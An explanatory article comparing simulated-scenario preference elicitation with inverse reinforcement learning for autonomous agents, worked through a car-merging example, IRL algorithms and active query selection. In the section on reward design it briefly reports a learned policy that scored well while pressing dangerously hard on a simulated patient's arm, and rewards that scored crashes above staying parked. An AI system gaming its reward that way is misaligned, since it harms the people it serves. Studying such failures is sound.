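# Learning what a person wants from an autonomous agent: simulated scenarios compared with inverse reinforcement learning

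## What are the two methods, and what does each take as evidence?

An autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car or a household robot, often has to act for a particular person in matters where people reasonably differ. Its designers therefore need to learn what that person wants, in a form that software can use. One method records the person's answers to scenarios, usually presented in a simulation. The other, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers goals that would explain the person's observed behaviour.

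An autonomous car stuck behind a slow lorry, with faster traffic in the next lane, can cut in now, wait for a proper space, or stay where it is. All three are legal and, in decent conditions, none is reckless. The best choice depends on how the owner weighs a comfortable gap against saving some time. She could explain her view in a sentence ("I don't like cutting people up, but I don't want to sit behind lorries either"), but the car couldn't use it until someone had turned it into numbers.

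A reward function gives each course of action a number, which is higher when the person would want that course more. The course of action is usually a trajectory, meaning a sequence of situations and actions, such as ten seconds of driving. Designers usually have the reward function weigh features, which are measurable properties such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car, rather than score the trajectory as a whole. The software then uses the reward function to work out a policy, which is a rule for choosing the car's action in each situation.

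The obvious plan is for an engineer to write the reward function by hand, perhaps with a setting for each owner. This goes wrong more often than one might expect. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for cars, in which software learns a policy by trying to collect as much reward as it can. For nine of the reward functions they could work out the score of two simple trips, one in which the car crashes halfway and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, and the strictest would have tolerated about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One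 of the nine belonged to a racing game, where road-safety standards hardly apply.)

The publications came from respected venues, so their mistakes probably reflect the difficulty of the task rather than carelessness. Driving involves progress, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' comfort and the interests of everyone outside the car. A designer has to identify all of these, measure each one and decide how much each counts relative to the others. An easier approach is to reward good driving habits instead of good outcomes, and Knox and colleagues found this in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward function penalised lane changes, which also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. An engineer could make the same mistake with the merging car. If the engineer hears that the owner dislikes cutting in and adds a stiff penalty for small gaps,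 the car may never merge.

That review is five years old, but the problem persists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on driving, cites a large survey by Abouelazm and colleagues as confirming its findings, and objects that most published driving rewards add everything into one number, so no consideration takes strict priority over another. Language models can now write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model drafts one as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically score far higher than human-written ones. Yet in a simulated care task, a policy that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In simulated walking and crawling, nine of 67 learned policies scored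 highly, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had co-written the paper, so this is thin evidence about naturalness in general, but the force on the arm is objectionable regardless of how many raters there were.

Both methods start from something the owner can do more easily than write a reward function, such as comparing trajectories or driving, and use a statistical procedure to infer the reward function from it. Knox and colleagues point out that scoring trajectories consistently is hard, while judging that one is better than another is sometimes easy.

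### Acting and answering

IRL takes demonstrations as its basic evidence. A demonstration is a trajectory that the person produces by doing the task. For example, a car's owner drives for a week, the car records her merges, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain them.

Scenario elicitation takes a person's answers as evidence. A designer or an algorithm chooses a situation and asks the person questions about it, called probes. For example, a medic might say which of two casualties to treat first, or a driver might rate a manoeuvre. Robotics researchers often use comparison queries, which are probes where the person picks the trajectory they prefer from two or more.

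Both methods use simulation, which can cause confusion. The United States Department of Defense classifies simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as in a field exercise without an enemy. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment, and an analyst can reproduce a result by entering the same starting conditions. The boundaries between these categories are unclear because the realism of the equipment and the extent of human participation both vary by degrees. The classification also has no category for simulated people operating real equipment.

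In this field, human-in-the-loop simulation belongs mainly to the virtual category. A real person takes part and influences the outcome, so nobody can reproduce a run exactly. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration has had air traffic controllers try out new automation procedures on simulated traffic. (In machine learning, the phrase more often means that people help build a model, for instance by choosing or labelling its data.) For preference learning, it makes sense for the term to include people who only judge what the simulation shows, as well as those at the controls.

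The same driving simulator can be used to collect both kinds of evidence. If the owner takes the wheel and merges, she gives a demonstration, and the recording goes to an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm. She can also answer a comparison query by watching two merges on the screen and picking one.

The methods differ in who chooses the situation and whether the person acts or answers questions. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, draws this contrast for robots: during a demonstration the robot is passive and the person steers it through a trajectory from scratch, whereas in a comparison query the robot can choose which trajectories to show. Whoever chooses the query can target what is still uncertain about the person. An observer of ordinary driving sees only the situations that happen to arise, so if the owner never meets a lorry that week, her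 driving contains no direct evidence of what she does behind one.

Some cases mix the two methods. For example, a researcher may stage an emergency in a simulator, with a lorry braking hard, and record what the driver does. Although the researcher chose the situation, this case fits better with IRL because the driver could do anything the wheel and pedals allow, rather than pick from a list of options.

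Economists similarly distinguish stated preferences, which people report in surveys, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from choices such as purchases. Answers to probes are stated preferences, and demonstrations are more or less revealed ones. The match is imperfect because a shopper typically picks among fixed goods at known prices, while each thing a driver does changes the situation she faces next. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, note that this makes IRL a different modelling problem from user modelling, where choices are static and the aim is to predict what customers want. Revealed preferences are also appealing partly because buyers pay for what they choose. Someone driving in a simulator acts but cannot get hurt, so her demonstrations may share some of the weaknesses of survey answers.

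### The merge in numbers

The merging problem can be cut down to a size that allows working by hand. Suppose that only two features matter, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the gap that the car leaves to other traffic, and the time it saves. The reward function is then

$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{gap} + (1 - w) \times \text{time saved}$$

where w is the weight that the owner puts on the gap. The car's software does not know w. It has three candidates, 0.2 for an owner in a hurry, 0.5 for one who weighs the two evenly and 0.8 for a cautious one, and before any evidence arrives it treats them as equally likely. The table gives the features of the three manoeuvres and their rewards under each candidate.

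| Manoeuvre | Gap | Time saved | Reward if w = 0.2 | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cut in | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| B, wait for a space | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| C, stay behind | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The hurried owner gets the highest reward from A, the even-handed owner from B, and the cautious owner from C. The reward for B is nearly the same for all three. When an owner chooses B, the evidence about what she wants therefore comes mainly from her rejecting A and C.

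This reward function is a weighted sum of the kind that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* criticises, because enough saved time can make up for any reduction in the gap. That is tolerable when all three manoeuvres are safe, but it would be a bad way to trade time against collisions.

### From a choice to a belief about the person

If the owner always took her best option, a single merge would settle the matter: seeing her wait for a space would prove that w is 0.5. Real people misjudge distances, get distracted, or barely care which of two similar options they get. Any inference therefore needs a choice model, an assumed link between a person's reward function and what she chooses or does. The standard one is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). Written out in full:

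$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \times \text{reward of that option})}{\text{sum of } \exp(\beta \times \text{reward}) \text{ over all the options}}$$

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best option. The merging example uses β = 5, which on this scale of rewards describes someone who chooses fairly unreliably. An owner with w = 0.2 then cuts in about 70% of the time, waits for a space 23% and stays behind 6%. For an owner with w = 0.5, the three manoeuvres are nearly equally good, and she takes her favourite, B, only 39% of the time. With β = 50, she would take it 86% of the time.

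*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form of the Boltzmann model. Suppose an observer knows only that the person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The Boltzmann model is then the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that adds the least further assumption, and a wider margin corresponds to a lower β. Psychologists and economists used models of this form long before roboticists did. Neither the derivation nor this earlier use is evidence that drivers choose this way, but the model is a reasonable default for an observer who knows little about how people go wrong.

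Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis applied this kind of model to observed behaviour. They treated IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the decision-theory problem of finding out whether someone prefers one event to another, and by how much. In their model, the probability of each action grows exponentially with the total future reward it makes possible, so an action with little immediate reward can still be likely if it leads to larger rewards later. They used Bayes' rule to compute a posterior from a record of actions, which is the probability of each candidate reward function given those actions. They left the choice of questions to later work.

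Jeon and colleagues interpret both answers and demonstrations through an idea they call reward-rational choice. They treat almost anything a person does around a robot as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody stated the options. To interpret the behaviour, an analyst has to specify the options and the trajectory each one stands for. In a comparison query, the options are the trajectories on the screen, while in a demonstration they are all the trajectories the person could have produced. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it alone, and it implies that they preferred the robot stopping where it was to whatever it was about to do.

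The set of options can matter as much as the choice. Suppose the merging car's owner chooses B. If she was driving, with A and C also available, the probability of B is 0.23, 0.39 or 0.29 for w = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so her choice slightly favours the even-handed candidate (w = 0.5). If she was answering a query that offered only B and C, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.56 and 0.31, so the same choice suggests an owner in a hurry (w = 0.2).

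The analyst knows what the options were in a query but has to guess them for a demonstration, and may guess wrong. For example, if no space was ever going to open up, a driver who cut in had turned down only C. However, a demonstration compares the person's choice with far more alternatives than a query could show. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug in it. Comparing two paths is uninformative about the goal because both paths end there, whereas a demonstration is informative because many of the paths the person might have taken never reach it.

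Once the options are fixed, both kinds of evidence go into the same calculation:

$$P(w \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(w) \times \prod_i P(\text{choice}_i \mid w, \text{options}_i, \beta_i)$$

The software multiplies each candidate's initial probability by the probability, under that candidate, of every choice the owner made, whether at the wheel or in reply to a question. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the owner waits for a space on the road and later picks B over C when asked, the candidates 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 end up with probabilities of about 37%, 44% and 18%.

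β has a subscript because people can be better at one task than another. Bıyık uses separate values for demonstrations and comparisons, which makes sense for a robot arm with many joints, since steering it is difficult even for someone who knows exactly what she wants. The product also assumes that, given the reward function, each choice is independent of the others, and that a single reward function underlies both what the owner does and what she says. The first assumption fails if a near miss makes her timid for the next ten minutes. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The merging example simplifies further by keeping β at 5 for both driving and answering.

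## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer preferences from behaviour?

Suppose the owner of the merging car takes the wheel, comes up behind the lorry and cuts in (manoeuvre A). With β = 5, the Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of about 0.70 if w is 0.2, 0.30 if w is 0.5 and 0.06 if w is 0.8. The three candidates were equally likely beforehand, so dividing each probability by their total of 1.07 gives the posterior: about 0.66 for the hurried owner, 0.29 for the even-handed one and 0.06 for the cautious one (all figures are rounded). If she cuts in again the next day, the hurried owner's probability rises to 0.84 and the cautious one's falls below 0.01.

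This is a small example of IRL, and it is easy only because there are three options, three candidates and one decision. A real drive contains thousands of small decisions, there may be dozens of weights to find, and nobody could list all the trajectories the owner might have driven. A more basic difficulty, which researchers encountered at the start, is that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

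### How the algorithms developed

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms. Two assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, and the third uses a limited set of observed trajectories. In all three, many reward functions make the observed policy optimal, a problem the paper calls degeneracy. One of these functions gives zero reward for everything, so all policies are equally good under it. To choose among them, Ng and Russell pick the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find it efficiently.

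In the merging example, cutting in is the best option for any w up to about 0.44, but its margin over the next-best manoeuvre is widest at w = 0, which describes an owner who doesn't care about the gap at all. Her driving gives no reason to prefer 0 to 0.3, so choosing the widest margin only breaks a tie. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also point out that the method needs a good estimate of what the person would do everywhere, including in situations she rarely enters, and that there is no margin to widen where two actions are equally good.

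Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set an easier target. Their algorithm may never find the person's reward function, but it produces a policy that does about as well as she does by her own standards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the reward a policy earns depends only on its feature totals, such as how much gap and how much saved time it accumulates on an average trip. A policy that matches the person's totals therefore earns what she earns, whatever her weights are. Write μ for the policy's totals, μ<sub>E</sub> for hers and w for the list of weights, scaled so that its length is at most 1. If the two sets of totals lie within a distance ε of each other, then

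$$|\,w \cdot \mu - w \cdot \mu_E\,| \le \varepsilon$$

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and searches for weights under which the person outscores it by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to its collection, and searches for weights under which the person still outscores every policy in the collection. It stops when no weights give her a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the numbers of rounds and demonstrations it needs grow only slightly faster than the number of features.

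To match the totals, the software may have to mix several policies, drawing one at random for each trip. A car that tossed a coin to decide between cutting in and staying behind would average 0.5 on the gap and 0.5 on time saved, while an owner who always waits for a space gets 0.6 and 0.5. For every possible w, the car's average reward is within 0.1 of hers, even though the car never waits for a space. Most owners probably would mind this, which suggests that the two features leave something out, since an owner who cared only about the weighted sum would hardly mind.

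Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) keeps the ambiguity in view instead of choosing a single answer. Its output is a posterior, as in the merging example. To handle a long trajectory, it scores each action by Q\*, the total future reward the person would collect if she took that action and then did the best thing at every later step:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{situation}, \text{reward function}) \propto \exp(\beta \times Q^*(\text{situation}, \text{action}))$$

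The software multiplies these probabilities along the trajectory. Since it cannot list every candidate reward function, it samples them in proportion to their posterior probability. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis think the way the original paper sets up the posterior is ad hoc and probably the paper's weakest point. Their version starts from an explicit assumption about which policies go with which reward functions. It also estimates β, which most later work takes as known.

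### Maximum entropy IRL

A model that scores one action at a time can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road and split later. The model gives each of the two options at the first junction 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. On the return trip, the junctions come in a different order and the probabilities change, although the roads are the same.

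Ziebart and colleagues score whole paths instead. They look for a probability distribution over paths whose average feature totals match the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they take the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. In it, the probability of a path ζ with feature totals f<sub>ζ</sub> is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

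where θ holds the weights and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all the paths. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to complete trajectories, with β folded into θ. The algorithm then chooses the weights that make the m demonstrations as probable as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\zeta_i \mid \theta)$$

The gradient of L, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

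$$\nabla L(\theta) = \bar{f} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

The first term is the average of the feature totals in the demonstrations, and the second is the average that the current weights predict. If the person saves more time than the weights predict, the algorithm raises the weight on time. When each action has only one possible outcome, L has no local peaks below its maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best fit. When chance affects the outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little influence on behaviour.

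Suppose the car records ten merges, in which the owner cuts in five times, waits for a space three times and stays behind twice. Her average gap is 0.41 and her average time saved is 0.62. With β still at 5, the search starts at w = 0.5, where the model predicts averages of 0.54 and 0.50. She leaves smaller gaps and saves more time than predicted, so the search lowers w. It stops at about w = 0.37, where the predictions match her averages.

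If her single cut-in were the only record, the same search would end at w = 0, as the widest-margin rule did. The posterior is less extreme, since it still gives the even-handed candidate a 29% chance. A method that returns only the best-fitting weights needs either many demonstrations or a penalty on extreme weights.

### Why it costs so much to compute

The second term of the gradient takes the most computation. To predict the average feature totals, the software has to work out how a person with the current weights would behave, which is a planning problem. Ziebart and colleagues solve it in two passes. The backward pass starts from the destination and calculates how much reward can still be collected from each situation, which gives the probability of each action. The forward pass starts from where the person began and uses those probabilities to calculate how often she would be expected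 to visit each situation. Multiplying these expected visits by the features gives the predicted totals.

When the algorithm adjusts the weights, its predictions become out of date, so it has to plan again. Abbeel and Ng's method also solves a planning problem in every round, and Bayesian IRL needs new values of Q\* for each candidate reward function. This takes almost no time with three manoeuvres, but on a road map the planning time determines whether the method is usable.

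### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of about 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They learned weights from a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. Given the start and destination, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72% for a rule that always picks the fastest route. The method matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route rule. The action-by-action model scored 78% and 51% on the same two measures.

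These weights describe the taxi drivers as a group. Ziebart and colleagues suggested that watching a single user would be enough to personalise the weights, but did not test this. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) also uses the learned preferences to infer a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the part of the route already driven.

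Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) described what was, as far as its researchers knew, the largest published application of IRL to a real problem. The model learned route preferences on a worldwide road graph with about 200 million states. The demonstrations were trips that users made over two weeks with the app's navigation running, with identifying details removed. They included 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. Training the final model took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

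To make this possible, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward function for each. They also merged road segments that offered no choice of direction, which together with a related trick made training 2.7 times faster. Simplifying the planning sped up training further. Their algorithm compares all paths as maximum entropy IRL does for the first few steps, then assumes that the driver takes the single best route to the destination. With an unlimited number of such steps it becomes maximum entropy IRL, with one step it becomes Bayesian IRL, and with none it becomes maximum margin planning, which developed from the widest-margin idea. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suspect that people plan like this too, weighing the nearby options and approximating the rest.

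A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the user's route exactly. For car trips worldwide, accuracy rose to 49.6%, from 42.8% for a system that chose the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 15.9% improvement that the paper reports is the relative gain. For mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was 24.1%, measured only in the places where Google had data. The table gives the share of exact matches for car trips in the nine metropolitan areas where the team compared methods.

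| Method | Simple weighted sum | Neural network plus a separate value for each road segment |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Ten careful steps, then the best route | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The last three methods are within half a percentage point of one another in each column, while the richer reward function adds almost five points to each. At this scale, the reward function's expressiveness mattered much more than which of these algorithms fitted it.

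Some of that gain comes from correcting errors in the map, which is useful for a navigation app but reveals little about drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model corrected the mistake by giving that one segment a large positive adjustment.

What people did is only indirect evidence of what they wanted. Barnes and colleagues accept that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' real preferences, because some of the demonstrated routes were poor. The users also had navigation switched on, so some presumably drove a route because the app suggested it.

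### What a reward function offers over copying

Behaviour cloning is a simpler approach that skips the reward function and trains software to predict the person's action in each situation. It avoids the repeated planning, but its errors can build up. A small mistake puts the car somewhere the person never was, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make a bigger mistake. Copying the person's exact path would be no better on a motorway, as Abbeel and Ng note, because the traffic is different every time.

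A reward function is useful mainly because the agent can plan with it in situations the person never demonstrated. Suppose that, after the single cut-in, the car meets the lorry again and another driver flashes their headlights to let it in. The car now has a fourth option, with a gap of 0.7 and time saved of 0.7. A system that copies the owner would cut in, because that is the only action she has demonstrated. A car using the posterior would work with an average w of about 0.32, which gives cutting in an expected reward of 0.64 and the new option 0.70, so it would choose the new option. The hurried owner would slightly prefer the cut-in (0.74 against 0.70), but the car has not yet inferred that she is hurried.

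Google needed a reward function for a related reason. A learned policy has to cover every combination of current position and destination. A reward function can score each road segment once, and ordinary route-finding software can then use those scores to find a route to any destination.

A reward function can also let an agent do better than the person who taught it. If the owner sometimes misjudges a gap, a system that copies her will repeat the mistake, but one that infers her goal can pursue it better. In experiments where the demonstrator's true reward function was known, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis derived policies that easily outperformed the demonstrator's own, as measured by that function.

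This works only if several conditions hold. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015) observe in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function based on features can be transferred between scenarios that describe the world with the same features. Google's adjustment for the Nottingham gate cannot help at a gate elsewhere because it is tied to one stretch of road. The features must also include whatever matters in the new situation. If the owner leaves more room in the rain but the car does not record rain, the weights inferred from her behaviour in a dry week will be wrong on a wet day.

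To plan, the agent also has to predict what its actions will lead to, such as whether the car behind will brake. The inferred reward function has to be close to the true one, which the demonstrations alone may not determine. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, for example, covers performance on the demonstrated task, but not whether the inferred weights are right for a different one.

### What demonstrations are good for

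A demonstration contains a lot of evidence because it records an action at every time step, whereas a comparison query yields a single choice, as Bıyık points out. During a ten-second merge, the owner repeatedly decides how hard to accelerate and when to start turning. Many of these actions follow from earlier ones, so they are not all independent evidence, but together they still narrow down the candidates.

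Researchers can also record demonstrations where the consequences are real. A commuter who picks a bad route arrives late, and a driver who cuts in too closely may damage her car. Even so, these demonstrations may not show the preferences that researchers want to learn. A taxi driver with the meter running has interests of his own, and may not take the routes his passengers would choose.

People can demonstrate skills they cannot describe. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but do not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. They find it easier to teach a young adult to drive by demonstration. IRL suits tasks like this, which a person can do well but whose reward weights they cannot specify. It loses this advantage when the person cannot do the task well, as with controlling a many-jointed robot arm.

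### Letting the algorithm choose the situation

So far, the algorithm has learned only from situations that happen to arise. The most dangerous situations seldom arise, but they are where an owner most needs the car to behave as she would want. Active IRL therefore chooses the situations in which the person gives her demonstrations.

Lopes and colleagues proposed active inverse reinforcement learning in 2009, with an algorithm that picks one situation at a time and asks the person what they would do in it. This is awkward for driving, which consists of many quick actions. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) argue in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is more natural to ask someone to "drive for a while in a simulator". Their algorithm picks the starting point, and the person drives from there.

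To pick it, the software samples reward functions from the current posterior. For each possible start, it simulates the trajectories that a person with each of those reward functions might produce, and estimates how much a demonstration from there would tell it. The measure is the expected information gain:

$$\text{EIG}(\text{start}) = \mathbb{E}\,[\log P(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{reward function}, \text{start}) - \log P(\text{trajectory} \mid \text{start})]$$

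The gain is high when different reward functions would lead to noticeably different trajectories, and zero when they would all lead to the same behaviour, even if that behaviour is hard to predict. Suppose the owner could start either behind the lorry or on an empty road with three equally good lanes. Before any evidence arrives, her choice is about equally unpredictable in both places, with 1.582 bits of uncertainty behind the lorry and 1.585 on the empty road. Selecting the start where her choice is least predictable would put her on the empty road, where her lane reveals nothing about w. The expected gain behind the lorry is about 0.30 bits.

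An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues makes this mistake. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested that method on a small grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. No action there is better than any other, so a simulated expert picks at random. The method kept selecting the jail for demonstrations and learned nothing useful. The paper's new methods found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

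The same paper distinguishes between querying a person to understand her and querying her to find a good policy. Understanding her requires the algorithm to continue until it has determined her weights, but for a good policy it can stop once it has determined which action is better, even if not by how much. For the second aim, the paper proposes PAC-EIG, a measure that identifies situations where the current policy may be making a serious mistake. In a 100-square grid with only two starting points, a version that concentrates on the squares the policy is likely to visit had made the policy optimal by the 50th query, ahead of the other methods. In a smaller grid where any square could be the start, the new methods did about as well as the best older one.

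PAC-EIG also has a proof that it will eventually produce a policy that is probably close to optimal, the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators. The proof gives only a loose upper bound on the number of queries needed. For 100 squares, five actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% tolerance on both the error and the chance of exceeding it, the bound is about nine trillion. The experiments needed far fewer, but their demonstrators were simulated and followed the Boltzmann model with a β that was given to the algorithm. The results therefore show that the selection rule works when the choice model is right, but not how well it would work with a real driver.

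Active IRL removes one of the main differences between IRL and scenario elicitation, because an algorithm can stage an emergency that a week of ordinary driving would not normally include. The person still acts instead of answering a question. But a designer cannot responsibly stage emergencies on a real road, so the demonstrations that active IRL most needs will usually have to come from a simulator, without real stakes.

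## How are preferences learned from answers to simulated scenarios?

In active IRL an algorithm picks the situation, but the owner still has to drive through it. In scenario elicitation she can answer without driving, by watching two simulated merges and picking the one she would rather have experienced as a passenger. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* because people struggle to demonstrate or score some trajectories, such as an aggressive manoeuvre.

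### One query from start to finish

The software first chooses a scene, which fixes every vehicle's position and speed. In the merging example, the car is behind the lorry with faster traffic in the next lane. The software then generates two trajectories by choosing two sequences of steering and acceleration and running each through the simulator's model of how cars move, so both show only what a car could do. Both start from the same scene because, if one began in light traffic and the other in heavy traffic, her choice might depend more on the traffic than on the driving.

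Suppose the query shows A (cut in) and C (stay behind), and she picks C. With only two options, the Boltzmann model depends on nothing but the difference between their rewards:

$$P(\text{picks C} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \times (\text{reward of A} - \text{reward of C}))}$$

If w is 0.2, A is worth 0.48 more than C, so with β = 5 she would pick C only 8% of the time. That probability rises to 50% if w is 0.5, because the two are then worth the same, and to 92% if w is 0.8. If the candidates start out equally likely, their posterior probabilities after she picks C are about 0.06 for the hurried owner, 0.33 for the even-handed one and 0.61 for the cautious one. The even-handed candidate is as likely as before, because such an owner would pick A or C with equal probability.

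When there are too many candidates to list, the software draws a sample of perhaps 1,000 sets of weights from the posterior, as in Bayesian IRL. After each answer, it updates the posterior, draws a new sample and uses that to choose the next query.

### Which pair to show

The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, and most pairs yield far less, so a great deal depends on the choice of pair. Sadigh and colleagues chose pairs by volume removal. When the software multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the owner's answer, the total drops below one until it rescales the results. The missing amount is the volume that the answer has removed. The rule looks for the pair whose less useful answer would still remove as much as possible. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write it in a form equivalent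 to this:

$$\max_{\text{pairs}} \; \min \{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\text{picks first} \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\text{picks second} \mid w)] \,\}$$

The pair A and C scores 0.5, since either answer removes half the volume. No pair can score higher, because the volumes that the two answers remove always add up to one. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method approached the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not synthesise them.

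But the rule gives its top score to a question that teaches the software nothing. Suppose the software shows the owner manoeuvre A twice and asks which she prefers. Under every candidate, each answer has a probability of 50%, so her answer halves every candidate's probability. That removes half the volume, the most any question can be expected to remove, but after rescaling, the posterior is the same as before. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that identical options always maximise expected volume removal, however many options the query has. They conclude that the rule has worked in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to get stuck on some other pair.

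Two options can be too similar for a person to compare without being identical. In their example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal picks the query that splits the range in half, so the robot shows the person 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference.

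Their alternative is expected information gain, which active IRL also uses to choose starting points. For a query it comes to

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w[\,H(\text{answer} \mid w)\,]$$

where H is entropy in bits, which is 1 for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term measures how unsure the software is about what the owner will answer. The second measures how unsure she would be herself, averaged over the candidates. A good query is one where the software can't predict her answer but she would have little trouble giving it. The table works this out for the merging example before she has answered anything.

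| Pair | Software's uncertainty (bits) | Owner's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| A and A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Volume removal rates the useless query as highly as the best one because it uses only the first column, the software's uncertainty about the answer. That uncertainty is just as high when the person answers at random as when they have a real preference.

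After she picks C, the most informative second query would compare A and C again, yielding 0.23 bits. That figure is calculated as if her second answer were independent of the first. A person who sees the same two merges twice will probably repeat her answer, so a sensible system would pose the same trade-off in a new scene.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The designer assigns each question a penalty in bits, the same unit as the gain, and the software stops once no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty for trying the owner's patience were 0.1 bits per question and she kept choosing C, the car would stop after three answers, with the cautious candidate at 86% probability. There is no obvious way to convert patience into bits, so in practice the designer has to tune the penalty.

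Researchers compared the two selection rules, information gain and volume removal, on 15 people in driving and tossing simulations and 12 people with a physical robot that reached for objects. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, a problem that information gain largely avoided. At the end of the two simulated tasks, people watched the behaviour that each set of answers had led to, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features in plain language beforehand to make them more consistent, so an ordinary owner may give less consistent answers.

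This calculation infers the owner's uncertainty from the choice model rather than measuring it directly. If β is wrong, or her answers change from day to day, the software may classify a hard question as easy.

### Driving and tossing

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, had ten people answer 150 comparison queries in each of two simulations. None had used either simulation before. In the driving task, the reward function weighed four features: distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other vehicle. In the tossing task, a robot throws a capsule-shaped object towards two baskets, and the features were the throw's maximum range and height, how much the object turned, and its final distance from the nearest basket.

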